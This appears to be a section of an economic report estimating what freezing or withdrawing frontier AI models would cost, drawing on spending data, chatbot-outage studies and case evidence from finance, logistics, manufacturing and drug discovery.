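The one percentage point is the least certain number in this calculation. Barrero and colleagues report that executives expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 2.25% over three years, or about 0.75% a year. That estimate covers all AI, including wider use of existing models, which a freeze would allow to continue, so it implies that one point a year from new models alone is too high. But the executives answered around late 2025, and models have improved quickly since. The research group Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index of model capabilities has risen by about 14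 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a two-year freeze would forgo 28 points, nearly three times the gap between OpenAI's o1-mini and its o3, which were released seven months apart. There is no reliable way to convert index points into output, and people who expect AI to speed up research across the board would estimate an annual productivity gain well above one point.

A low elasticity of substitution between AI and people makes a withdrawal more damaging, but it would make a freeze on new models less costly. By Hulten's rule, if AI is 2% of costs, new models have to make it about 65% more useful in a year to add 1% to output. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same improvement adds 0.8%. With an elasticity of 0.1, it adds only 0.2%, because when work needs AI and people in nearly fixed proportions, a shortage of people soon limits output. Baqaee and Farhi find that a similar effect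 took 20 percentage points off US productivity growth between 1948 and 2014, as slow-improving industries took up a growing share of the economy. Newer models may not face this limit if they can do whole jobs that older ones couldn't, because that would change the elasticity itself.

Safety conditions on release fall between the two. If testing delays every new model by three months, and new models add one percentage point to annual growth, output stays about 0.25% below where it would otherwise be for as long as the rule lasts.

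### When a freeze would not be enough

All of this assumes that a government can choose the cheaper restriction. Barnett warns that a freeze is not enough if the dangerous model already exists. A freeze on training also doesn't entirely stop existing models from becoming more capable, because programmers can connect them to better tools and work out how to instruct them.

The objection is sound, but it doesn't show that restriction is unaffordable. It means the cost should be calculated from the withdrawal rows, where it depends on the size of the cut, and withdrawing one model is a far smaller cut than shutting down all AI. The objection is also a reason to freeze early, before customers start using a model that would later have to be withdrawn. Weighing that reason against the forgone growth requires a model of when to restrict.

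The cost of a restriction is harder to calculate for security, because the loss would come as break-ins and stolen money, which neither cost share nor elasticity captures. Companies use AI to find flaws in their software before attackers do, so how good a model they need depends on what attackers have. If a freeze binds everyone, defenders lose little, because attackers have the same models. If it binds only companies that obey the law, a foreign intelligence service or a well-funded gang could attack a bank with a newer model than the bank is allowed to use.

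Exempting security work, the obvious answer, would require someone to train the exempted model, which may be what the freeze was meant to prevent, and then to stop anyone from stealing it. The case for an exemption is therefore stronger when the freeze is meant to prevent careless public release than when it is meant to prevent a model from escaping human control.

### What the newest models add

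The cost of withdrawing the newest models depends on how much better they are than the models firms would use instead. One clue is how quickly a new capability becomes cheap. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In early 2025, a model from OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

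The fall is fastest when a capability is new, at 66% a quarter, and slows to 32% after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that a developer can charge extra for a new capability only until competitors match it. If so, a firm without access to the newest model could usually buy the same capability cheaply within a year or so. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* similarly reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

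Part of this would continue under a freeze. Luna was a new model but did no better on that test than the o3-series model, so a freeze on greater capability would have allowed it, though a freeze on all new training would have blocked it.

Firms save less than these figures imply. The calculation assumes that buyers always move to the cheapest adequate model, but Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, citing the underlying report, notes that real users don't keep switching. Developers may also train models specifically to do well on the tests. Using more than 21,000 posted prices, Zhu (2026) found in *The Price of Intelligence* that prices fell much more slowly, by about 52% a year after adjusting for quality. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because newer models use more tokens, the small chunks of text by which developers charge, to do the same job. A firm's bill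 for finished work may therefore not fall even as old capabilities get cheaper. Dropping the tests whose questions may have leaked into training data changes Zhu's estimate by two-thirds.

Buyers' choices are better evidence of what the newest models are worth to them. Ramp, which handles corporate cards and bills for more than 70,000 US businesses, publishes figures on these choices. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* calls Fable 5 the best model ever sold and puts its price at about $10 per million tokens, twice that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In its first month, Fable 5 made up 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of what they spent there. By late August its share of spending had stalled at 11%, according to Fortune's *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point* (2026). In another breakdown of Ramp's data, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reposted,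 Fable 5 took 8% of July spending on Anthropic's models, while the older Opus 4.8 took 28%. Willison thinks Fable 5's cost put buyers off.

Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that some companies have gone further and made cheaper models the default for their staff. But the top-tier Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra families still accounted for 69.5% of spending in October, slightly more than the month before, according to Kharazian (2026) in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*.

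These shares allow a rough estimate. If half the price of Fable 5 is a premium for its extra capability over the next best model, that premium made up about 6% of all Anthropic spending. Withdrawing Fable 5 would then resemble the 5% cut in the first table, which reduces output by about 0.1% at any of the elasticities. If half the price of the whole top tier is also a premium, which is a guess, the share is about 35%. Withdrawing the whole tier would then be a little worse than the 30% cut, which reduces output by anywhere from 0.7% to more than 4%.

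Both estimates probably miss some of the cost, because buyers pay a premium only if the model is worth at least that much to them, and some would have paid far more. But the firms in Ramp's token data are more technical than most, which probably pushes the estimates up.

Spending on AI is also very uneven. Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from business customers, and that most of this 1% are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. They spend a median of $10,200 per employee a month, while the median firm spends $16.32, or about $196 a year. Similarly, more than half of the executives Barrero and colleagues surveyed expected to spend no more than $200 per employee in 2026.

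Suppose that in the worked example, instead of every firm spending 2% of its costs on AI, firms making up 8% of the economy spend 25% and the rest spend nothing. Total AI spending is the same. With an elasticity of 0.1, a 30% cut reduces the heavy users' output by 19%, but the national loss is about 1.6% instead of 4.2%. The lower figure holds only if other firms can do without what the heavy users make. If the heavy users run the software that banks and hospitals depend on, the damage spreads through the links between industries that Baqaee and Farhi's model includes.

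The heavy users may also find it easier to switch than the example assumes. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* finds that they typically buy from several AI suppliers, and Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* describes their contracts as not very restrictive. This helps if a government withdraws one company's model, but not if it withdraws the whole top tier.

It is less certain whether companies' staff could take back the work that AI now does. Stevens (2026) observes in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* that business use of AI drops sharply at weekends, as other company spending does, and concludes that people still direct most of that use. Someone who directs a model every day knows what the work is for, but a programmer who has never written software without one may know little else about how to do it.

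Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October spending that Kharazian could assign to a department. Customer support's share had grown from 0.8% in June to 13.3%, and he expects that kind of work to move to cheaper, faster models. If he is right, AI's share of costs could keep rising across the economy while mostly the people who write software depend on frontier models.

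## Dependence on AI in finance

Banks have for years used AI models to score loan applicants and flag suspicious card payments, and trading firms have used them to look for patterns in prices. A restriction on frontier AI would not affect these models, which are each built for one task, but it could affect the general-purpose language models that firms have added more recently to read documents, draft reports, answer customers and write code.

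### What would stop and what would carry on

The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the body that coordinates national financial regulators, describes how financial firms use traditional and generative AI. Banks use traditional AI for credit risk and fraud detection, but are more cautious about using AI for core financial decisions. Insurers are gradually replacing or supplementing fixed rules with AI in underwriting and claims handling. Systematic trading firms and large asset managers adopted machine learning early, but there is little evidence that anyone lets generative AI trade entirely on its own.

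Some of the report's case studies compare a task before and after a firm adopted AI, which suggests what the firm would go back to without it. The last column of this table is inferred from those cases.

| Task | What does it now | If the firm lost all general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting small businesses likely to miss loan repayments | Narrow machine-learning models | No change |
| Stopping card fraud | Detection rules; an AI agent proposes new ones and analysts approve them | Existing rules keep working; analysts write new ones themselves |
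| Drafting a credit proposal for a small business | Generative AI, in 15 minutes | More than a day |
| Drafting a preliminary insurance assessment | AI, in about 45 seconds | One to three business days |
| Preparing for meetings with corporate clients | AI platform that gathers news and research | About twice the preparation time |

The narrow models do some of the most valuable work. In 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, one regional bank's models flagged more than 95% of the small-business loans that later went bad, at least three months in advance. At a different bank, the fraud agent has helped write or update three-quarters of the card fraud rules, and fraud losses fell by over 20% in a year. If the bank lost the agent, fraud would probably rise gradually, as criminals found ways around rules that analysts were slower to update.

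The other tasks would slow down, depending on staffing. The insurer receives about 4,000 requests for assessments a month. If each takes half an hour by hand, that is 2,000 hours of work, or about 13 full-time employees. If the insurer still has them, customers would wait a day or two for a quote, as they used to. About 2,000 requests a month would go unanswered if it has kept only half of them. Underwriters at this insurer still review each draft, so some employees know how to do the work.

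Losing access to a model is more likely to stop transactions outright when the model does work that the law requires before they can go ahead. A bank has to check a new customer's identity before opening an account, so if it has neither a model nor staff to do this, it has to turn customers away. Losing a customer service chatbot is less disruptive, because customers can wait in a queue.

Few of these tasks seem to need the newest models. The bank that drafts credit proposals with generative AI reports just over 80% accuracy in extracting financial data, so staff have to correct many errors. A better model would help them, but the bank finds the current one useful enough to keep. Software and cyber security work is more likely to need the newest models. The insurer's programmers used AI to write six million lines of code in 2025, and a better coding model can save them time on almost any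 task.

### How much of this matters to the firms

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of firms used AI. Among insurers the figure was 95%, according to Tech Monitor. The median firm had nine uses for AI and expected to have 21 within three years. But foundation models, the large pre-trained models that include language models, accounted for only 17% of uses.

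The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) reports that, by firms' own ratings, about 12% of their foundation-model uses were highly material, meaning important to the firm. That works out to about 2% of all their AI uses.

The 2% figure is also old. The Financial Stability Board thinks adoption has accelerated since 2024. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) cites research in which 95% of large financial firms had widely deployed or embedded newer AI tools in their data and technology processes, but this measures use rather than dependence. In its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the Bank of England promised a new edition of its survey for 2026, which should show whether firms now consider more of these uses important.

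### Chatbot outages as experiments

AI services sometimes fail by accident, which lets economists study the effects of losing AI even though firms rarely switch it off on purpose. Stock markets record every trade, so economists can compare trading during an outage with trading at other times.

*Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) examines eight major ChatGPT outages during US trading hours between February and August 2023. The outages lasted two hours on average, and trading volume fell by roughly 10% of its average, according to *Generative AI and the stock market* (Chong). Volume did not fall until about 30 minutes after an outage began, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders. The fall was larger for companies that had just released news and for those with more shares held by institutions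 that trade frequently.

*Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information* (Blankespoor, Croom and Grant, 2024) surveyed 2,175 retail investors, private individuals who trade for themselves, and found that nearly half already used generative AI, mainly to gather and interpret information. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) examined retail trading during 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024, which lasted from 16 minutes to six and a half hours. For each five-minute interval of an outage, it compared trading in a company's shares with trading in the same shares at the same time of day on the five previous trading days. Across 2,340 companies, retail trading volume fell by 5.6% during outages and the number of retail trades fell by 6.3%.

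The estimate is imprecise, and its standard error implies that the true fall in volume could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. As a check, He repeated the analysis as if each outage had happened a day earlier, when there should have been no effect. Neither result was statistically significant, but one narrowly missed the loosest usual threshold.

Some investors presumably switched to Gemini or Claude during the outages, so He regards her figures as a lower bound on AI's overall influence. The figures are a better guide to the effect of withdrawing one company's model, because investors could switch in that case too.

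Both studies found that prices moved less during ChatGPT outages and that trades had less effect on prices, but they explain this in opposite ways. Cheng and colleagues think that well-informed investors were trading less, and they find that trading with ChatGPT's help makes prices more informative in the long run. The other study's explanation is that ChatGPT gives many people the same view at once, so they overreact together. When ChatGPT was available, prices fell for several minutes after heavy retail selling and recovered within days. During outages, this pattern weakened and volatility fell by about 9%. The part of volatility common to the whole market fell by 27.5%, and the part specific to each company fell by 12.1%.

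The two explanations are compatible, because a market could gain from AI and also have too many investors using the same model. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* finds that prices took longer to absorb information during outages, which supports Cheng and colleagues. But in its theoretical model, language models make markets more efficient only up to a point, after which users' shared errors outweigh the better information.

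A newer study could show whether investors depend on one provider or on AI in general. *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (LeCompte, 2026) describes how Runjing Lu, Yongxin Xu and Luka Vulicevic collected data on outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March 2023 and November 2025. They separate severe outages at a single provider from outages at several providers at once, and examine how share prices respond to company news that arrives while a model is down. If investors can easily switch providers, losing one should matter much less than losing several.

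### Why a fall in trading is not a large loss

These studies show that many investors relied on ChatGPT as early as 2023, but not that the economy lost much during its outages. A share trade transfers ownership without changing what the company produces, and an investor who can't use ChatGPT during an outage can often make the same trade a few hours later.

The drop in trading is also small. US exchanges are open for six and a half hours a day, so a two-hour outage covers about 31% of the trading day. If volume falls by 10% during the outage and nobody makes up the missing trades later, the day's volume falls by about 3%. Investors who did trade during outages paid slightly less, because the effective gap between buying and selling prices narrowed by 4.4%, according to He.

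Chong's comparison with a power cut makes the effect of the ChatGPT outages sound larger. In earlier research, stock turnover fell by 3% to 7% on the first full day of a power cut that affected 0.5% of US electricity customers. The ChatGPT outages, however, affected all ChatGPT users, so the comparison does not mean that investors need ChatGPT more than they need electricity.

Private gains from AI can overstate what the public would lose from a restriction. *Generative AI and Asset Management* finds that hedge funds using generative AI earn abnormal returns (returns beyond what their risks would explain) 2 to 4 percentage points a year higher than non-adopters do. Much of that gain probably comes at the expense of the investors on the other side of their trades. If every fund lost the models at once, the adopters would lose their advantage, but investors as a group would lose far less. The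 lasting harm would be less accurate prices, which could direct money to worse companies. Outages of a few hours are too short to show that harm, and so was Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023.

Trading data also don't cover most of what banks and insurers do with AI. If losing AI kept a bank from checking loan documents for a week, borrowers would suffer losses, but the bank's share price and trading volume might hardly change.

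### How many firms share the same suppliers

One bank losing its model is mainly that bank's problem. It becomes a concern for supervisors if many firms rely on the same supplier. Suppliers outside the firm provided a third of the AI uses in the UK survey, up from 17% in 2022. The survey also asked firms to name their main suppliers:

| Type of supplier | Share of all suppliers named that were among the top three |
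|---|---|
| Cloud computing | 73% |
| AI models | 44%, up from 18% in 2022 |
| Data | 33% |

The three leading model suppliers' 44% is a share of the supplier names that firms gave, not a share of firms. If each firm named three suppliers, the share of firms using at least one of the leaders could be as low as 44%, if the same firms named all three, or as high as 100%, if the answers were spread more evenly. The figure shows that the market became more concentrated, but not how many firms would be affected if a government withdrew a leading model.

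Other countries' surveys are less detailed. The Financial Stability Board reports that many smaller Swiss institutions rely entirely on outside suppliers for AI, and over 90% of Swiss firms that use AI use chatbots from AI companies. In Japan, many firms buy AI from vendors, and some use open-source models to limit their reliance on particular suppliers. A bank that runs an open model on its own computers could keep using it if the developer stopped offering it, unless the government also banned its use.

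Some dependence on AI is hard for firms to see. A bank might buy fraud software, a customer service chatbot and a document reader from three companies that all use the same language model. The Financial Stability Board warns that suppliers may change the model inside a product without giving enough notice, so a bank that checked last year may no longer know which models it depends on.

### When many banks lose the same model

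A bank can plan to switch to another provider's model if the one it uses becomes unavailable, and laws in some places require such exit plans. The plan may work for one bank but fail if many banks have to switch on the same day.

Suppose supplier A handles 50% of the financial sector's AI work, B handles 30% and C handles 20%, and B and C can each take on a fifth more work. If a bank with 1% of the sector's work leaves A, B or C can easily serve it. If a government withdraws A's model from everyone, B and C can together take on only another 10% of the sector's work, which leaves 40% without a supplier until they add computers. The elasticity of substitution is therefore lower for the sector than for any single bank, at least at first. Prices would rise, and the firms that could pay most would get the spare capacity, which might leave smaller banks that do essential work without any.

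Losing a model could leave many banks with an expensive backlog, but it would cause a financial crisis only if the model did something other firms need immediately, such as screening payments before they go out. If payments stopped at several large banks, customers might be unable to pay their bills and depositors might move their money elsewhere. In markets, traders who could no longer assess their positions might stop trading, which would make it harder for others to raise cash. The Financial Stability Board similarly argues that importance, concentration and a lack of substitutes need not be dangerous separately but could be dangerous together when a service fails.

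This combination seems to have been uncommon in 2024, because firms rated so few foundation-model uses as highly material. It could become common with little change in overall adoption if a few large banks moved their payment checks to the same model.

Even while access continues, markets might become less stable if firms that share the same models all buy or sell at the same time. Withdrawing the models could then reduce this risk while creating another. But it is unclear whether shared models make markets more or less stable. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems (2026)* simulates a market for a single asset and replaces traders who buy and sell at random with language models from one family. Pricing errors fell steadily as the models' share of the market grew, and they were smallest with the models that traded most forcefully against a mispricing. This suggests that similar behaviour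 can make prices more accurate if the models are right. Because the simulation has only one asset, it doesn't test what happens when funds need to sell many assets at once to repay loans.

### What supervisors worry about now

In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board judged that financial firms made "apparently limited use" of generative AI for critical functions. It also found little empirical evidence that AI-driven correlations affected market outcomes. UK firms ranked critical dependence on outside suppliers as the second-largest AI-related risk to the financial system, behind cyber security. They also expected it to grow more than any other risk over the following three years, according to techUK's *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption*.

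In 2026, supervisors' public warnings have focused more on attacks and AI agents. In August, the Financial Stability Board's chair told G20 finance ministers and central bank governors that, because of frontier models, firms should prepare for more software vulnerabilities and faster patching (ABA Banking Journal, *FSB chair urges financial institutions, tech providers to prepare for AI risks*, 2026). In its final guidance in October, the board said firms should set clear triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval (CNA, *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*).

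That advice could reduce dependence as a side effect, because a bank that needs people to approve an agent's work has to keep staff who understand that work. But the guidance also encourages banks to adopt AI. According to PYMNTS, it lists a weaker ability to detect and manage cyber threats among the risks of not using AI. A bank that follows the guidance may come to need a frontier model for its cyber defences.

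UK regulators are not proposing special rules for AI in finance. The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA expects firms to apply existing requirements, but found that some had deployed AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them. The AI Consortium, a forum the Bank of England and the FCA set up with industry, was due to report later in 2026 on risks including reliance on a few model suppliers, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026).

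Supervisors still know little about how easily firms could replace a model. The Financial Stability Board surveyed its members in early 2025 and found little evidence that they were examining this in depth. The Board suggests comparing the price and performance of widely used AI services. This comparison would help show whether a rival's model is good enough for one bank, but supervisors would also need to know how much spare capacity the rival has to serve many banks switching at once.

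## Dependence on AI in logistics, manufacturing and drug discovery

If a bank lost its AI, it would mostly fall behind on paperwork. A delivery company could miss that day's deliveries, and a drug company could lose a year on a project, though patients might not notice the delay until the 2030s. But much of the AI in warehouses and factories consists of narrow models, which a restriction on frontier AI would not affect.

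### Logistics

Logistics companies used narrow models long before ChatGPT. Forecasting models use past sales to estimate how much stock each warehouse will need. Routing software takes a list of addresses, vans and delivery times and searches for a cheap set of routes. Warehouse-control software sends robots and conveyor belts to the right shelves. In July 2025, Amazon introduced a model called DeepFleet to coordinate its warehouse robots and said it would cut their travel time by 10%. Amazon calls it a foundation model, but it does only one job. By Amazon's estimate, the same trips would take about 11% longer without it, which would raise costs but wouldn't close a warehouse.

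Losing this software altogether would be much worse, and customers would notice within hours. A depot whose vans leave at 7 a.m. needs a route plan before then. Drivers who know the area could reuse yesterday's routes, but they would drive more miles and deliver some parcels late. A warehouse built for robots would find it harder to keep working, because people can't easily pick goods from shelves laid out for machines. Bad forecasts would take longer to cause problems, because the warehouse can sell the stock it already has.

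Companies use general-purpose language models to handle the messages and small decisions involved in shipping. ITLN's *C.H. Robinson deploys AI agents to accelerate global freight routing* (2026) describes how a large freight broker cut its quoting time from days to minutes. project44 (2026), which sells shipment-tracking software, reports that its agents book loading slots, deal with missed pickups and contact carriers about missing data. The agents handle more than 30,000 exchanges a week, up from 500. At five minutes each, these would take people 2,500 hours, or a week's work for about 63 people. Divided among all of project44's customers, that is not much work for people to take back.

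Agents like these probably don't need the newest models. According to FreightWaves' *Project44 unveils fleet of AI agents at customer event Decision44* (2026), Jonathan Scherr, project44's chief strategy officer, told customers that models such as Claude, GPT or Gemini are not enough by themselves, and that their value comes from the data added to them. Project44 sells that data, so he has a reason to say this. Still, asking a haulier where a lorry is takes little intelligence. The company could probably move its agents to an older model more easily than its customers could replace the company.

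If an AI system becomes unavailable, firms have to fall back on staff, and some have cut their staff deeply. In April 2026 the software company FarEye launched an AI dispatcher that plans routes, manages driver rosters and recovers failed deliveries. Maritime Logistics Professional's *FarEye Launches PILOT Agentic AI Dispatcher* (2026) reports the company's claims that dispatchers' hours fall by 95% and that each hub needs three to five times fewer dispatchers. At those rates, a hub that had ten dispatchers working a combined 400 hours a week would keep two or three, who would spend 20 hours a week in total on dispatch. If the AI stopped, they could work 80 to 120 hours on dispatch by dropping all their other tasks, but at least 70% of the old workload would go undone until the hub found more people.

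Those numbers come from marketing, and most of the industry has probably not gone so far. Express Computer's *Shipsy Launches AgentFleet, an AI Workforce for Logistics Operations*, which announces a rival product, describes logistics as still highly manual. A company selling automation has a reason to say so, but Raghuram Rajan, a finance professor and former governor of India's central bank, gives a similar picture as an outsider. He writes in Mint that some early adopters have bots negotiating contracts and matching invoices to deliveries, but he thinks mainstream businesses are adopting AI slowly and can use only modest capabilities.

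### What happened when shipping lines and airlines lost their software

The best evidence on how a logistics company copes without its software comes from the June 2017 cyberattack on Maersk, the Danish company that then carried nearly a fifth of the world's shipping containers. Malware called NotPetya disabled computers across the company. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, told the World Economic Forum in January 2018 that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days while handling shipments by hand, and that volume had fallen by only about 20%. Maersk put the cost at up to $300 million, or about 1% of its 2017 revenue.

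Maersk's outage is only indirect evidence about AI. Maersk lost its email, bookings and cargo records together. A company that lost a language model would still have all of these, so its staff could start on the backlog immediately. Maersk was lucky in other ways, because its customers could use other shipping lines, its staff still knew how to do the work, and it had its old systems back after ten days. A government that withdrew a model would take it from every shipping line at once and might never restore it.

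The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 more closely resembles the withdrawal of an AI model, because it hit many companies on the same day. Microsoft estimated that a faulty update from the security company crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Most US airlines recovered within a few days, but Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-scheduling software couldn't catch up with the changes. Delta put its losses at around $500 million. An industry's average loss can therefore hide large differences between firms hit by the same failure.

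### Manufacturing

Manufacturers use AI mainly for inspection, maintenance, scheduling and design. A camera photographs each part, and a model trained on pictures of good and faulty parts picks out the faulty ones. Sensors measure a machine's vibration or temperature, and another model warns when the readings drift from normal. Scheduling software assigns jobs to machines, and design software tests shapes in simulation before anyone builds a prototype.

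Most of these are narrow models running on the company's own hardware, because a distant data centre would respond too slowly for a production line and managers don't want an internet fault to stop it. They would keep working if general-purpose models were frozen or withdrawn. They would need retraining when the product changed, for example on pictures of a new car body, but a company can do that with ordinary computers.

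Even if a factory did lose a narrow model, production might continue. BMW uses AI to monitor the conveyors at its Regensburg plant, and estimated in 2023 that this avoided about 500 minutes of stoppages a year. The plant finishes a car roughly every minute, so that is about 500 cars, or less than half a day's output. Without the model, BMW could service the conveyors on a fixed schedule and repair more breakdowns. Losing an inspection model is more urgent, because faulty parts would start moving down the line within minutes and the manager would have to put people at the inspection station or stop the line.

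General-purpose models are used more in factory offices, where engineers use them to write control software and search manuals. Some companies also use AI to work out how to make new products. AstraZeneca hopes an AI agent will eventually halve the time it takes to develop manufacturing processes for its drugs, according to Fierce Biotech's *From drug development to M&A, Big Pharmas showcase AI's 'measurable impact'*. If AstraZeneca lost that agent, new production lines would start later, but existing ones would keep running.

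Robots could make factories more dependent on broad AI models. A robot that takes spoken instructions and handles unfamiliar parts needs a much broader model than a camera that checks welds. If factories came to rely on such robots, withdrawing the model could stop production. The headline adoption surveys don't measure how close factories are to that level of reliance.

### How the Jaguar Land Rover shutdown spread

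On 1 September 2025, a cyberattack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that grades such incidents, estimated that the attack cost the UK £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 other organisations, according to Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*. ITPro gives the centre's range as £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, excluding any ransom. The centre did not expect a full recovery until January 2026, according to MCAC's *Jaguar Land Rover hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history* (2025).

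When Jaguar Land Rover stopped making cars, it stopped needing parts, so its suppliers lost sales, as did the firms that supplied them. Some suppliers were also still waiting to be paid for parts they had already delivered. More than three weeks into the shutdown, Jaguar Land Rover's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) announced that the company had restored enough computing capacity to start clearing the backlog of payments. The Record's *Jaguar Land Rover cyberattack cost $2.5 billion, says monitoring group* reports that the shutdown threatened to bankrupt businesses in the supply chain.

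Jaguar Land Rover bears more than half the cost, according to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*. That leaves less than £950 million for other organisations, or under £190,000 each on average. A large parts maker could absorb such a loss, but a workshop that sells mainly to one carmaker might close. An estimate of what restricting frontier models would cost manufacturers could therefore miss nearly half the damage if it left out their suppliers and dealers.

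As with Maersk, the attack mostly shows dependence on ordinary software. The systems Jaguar Land Rover listed during its recovery handled invoices, parts logistics and finance. Losing a language model would do similar harm only if the company couldn't order or pay for parts without it. A manufacturer could reach that point by replacing its purchasing staff with AI agents.

### Drug discovery

A drug project usually starts with a target, often a protein involved in a disease. Chemists need to know the protein's shape to design a molecule that fits it. They then make the molecule, test it and revise the design, sometimes many times, before anyone plans a trial in people.

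Drug companies now use AI at each of these steps. Novartis used it to help find five targets for kidney disease, according to CNA's *Big Pharma, with eye on Anthropic, says AI is shrinking drug discovery*. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins. Fierce Biotech reports that AstraZeneca's own design software, Reinvent, has halved the time needed to identify promising molecular structures. At Novo Nordisk, designing and testing a new molecule used to take about 64 weeks, in eight rounds of eight weeks, and now takes 12 weeks, in three rounds of four.

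Drugmakers also use AI to plan trials. For a 14,000-person trial of a cholesterol drug, Novartis replaced a site selection process of four to six weeks with a two-hour meeting (Fick and Erman, 2026, *Drugmakers turn to AI to speed trials and regulatory submissions*).

AlphaFold and Reinvent are narrow tools, and a company that runs its own copy could keep using it if frontier models were withdrawn. But scientists increasingly use general-purpose models to operate such tools. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reports that Mythos 5 sped up parts of drug design about tenfold by running specialised protein-design software. Without it, scientists would have to run the software themselves. They would still have their companies' experimental data, which may be harder to replace than any model. Neither Novo Nordisk nor Sanofi gives AI developers its proprietary data for training, according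 to Ya Libnan's *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026).

Without AI, drugmakers would fall back on outside contractors for regulatory paperwork. They have to keep thousands of pages consistent across countries, and AstraZeneca's finance chief told Fick and Erman that this often means hiring expensive contractors.

### How many AI-designed drugs there are

By March 2026, researchers had counted 129 AI-enabled drug candidates from 69 companies in human trials, up from about 117 eight months earlier. The term "AI-enabled" is loose and doesn't mean that AI designed the whole drug. Heffernan, citing an analysis in the journal *Cancer Treatment Reviews*, reports in *AI is finding drugs faster* that only five of the 129 had reached Phase 3, the large trials that companies normally need for approval.

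Whether any AI-designed drug has reached the market depends on how "AI-designed" is defined. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't record whether a developer used AI (IntuitionLabs, 2026). In September 2026, it approved lirafugratinib for a bile duct cancer (FDA, 2026). Heffernan traces the drug to Relay Therapeutics, whose discovery platform combines computer models with laboratory work. Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, is a clearer case of AI design because its developer, Insilico Medicine, credits AI with finding the target and designing the molecule. Its Phase 3 trial of 320 patients in China should run until the end of 2029, according to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026).

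The cost of losing AI in drug discovery depends on whether AI leads to better drugs or only finds candidates sooner. Phase 1 trials mostly test whether a drug is safe, and Phase 2 trials test whether it seems to work. Heffernan collects success rates for both phases from several analyses. The last column is the product of the two rates, which estimates the share of drugs that pass both phases.

| Drugs | Pass Phase 1 | Pass Phase 2 | Pass both |
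|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled, *Cancer Treatment Reviews* | 77.8% | 19.5% | 15% |
| AI-derived, Boston Consulting Group (2024) | 80–90% | about 40% | 32–36% |
| Whole industry | 52% | 29% | 15% |

In the newer count, AI-enabled drugs do much better than other drugs in Phase 1 but lose the whole advantage in Phase 2. In the older count, they are more than twice as likely as other drugs to pass both phases. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports a result between the two. At smaller companies, 75% of AI-enabled programmes passed Phase 1, and they passed Phase 2 at about the same rate as their peers. The samples are too small to show which result is right. In a count of 117 AI-enabled drugs that IntuitionLabs cites, only eight had completed Phase 2.

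A plausible reason for the weaker results in Phase 2 is that a model can help make a molecule that binds to its target and isn't toxic, but the drug will still fail if the target was the wrong one for the disease. City News Service quotes the Nobel laureate chemist Michael Levitt as saying that there are good computer models of atoms and proteins but not of patients. Santoro (2026) argues that the search for molecules was never the costly, failure-prone part of making a medicine.

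Vas Narasimhan, the head of Novartis and a member of Anthropic's board, is much more optimistic. He thinks AI could cut development from twelve years to seven or eight and double the success rate from 8% to 16%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*. He doesn't expect biological testing to get much shorter, but he attributes about 40% of the twelve years, or 4.8 years, to waiting for information and running operations. AI would have to eliminate more than four-fifths of that time to reach even eight years. Waqas Haque, an oncologist who helped compile the count of 129, told Reuters that he doesn't expect AI drugs to win approval any faster, because human trials and regulators still take time.

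### Why patients would not notice at first

If AI were withdrawn from drug research, existing medicines would still be available, because factories make them by methods that regulators have already approved and don't need to redesign the molecules. The loss would come later, as some new drugs arrived late or not at all.

At Novartis, the average time from starting a project to choosing a drug candidate has fallen from three years to between 18 months and two years, according to Ya Libnan. If a government withdrew AI in January 2027, and a project starting that month took three years again, followed by eight years of trials and approval, the drug would reach patients in early 2038 instead of between mid-2036 and early 2037. A freeze would do less harm to this project because the company would keep the tools that had already shortened the work.

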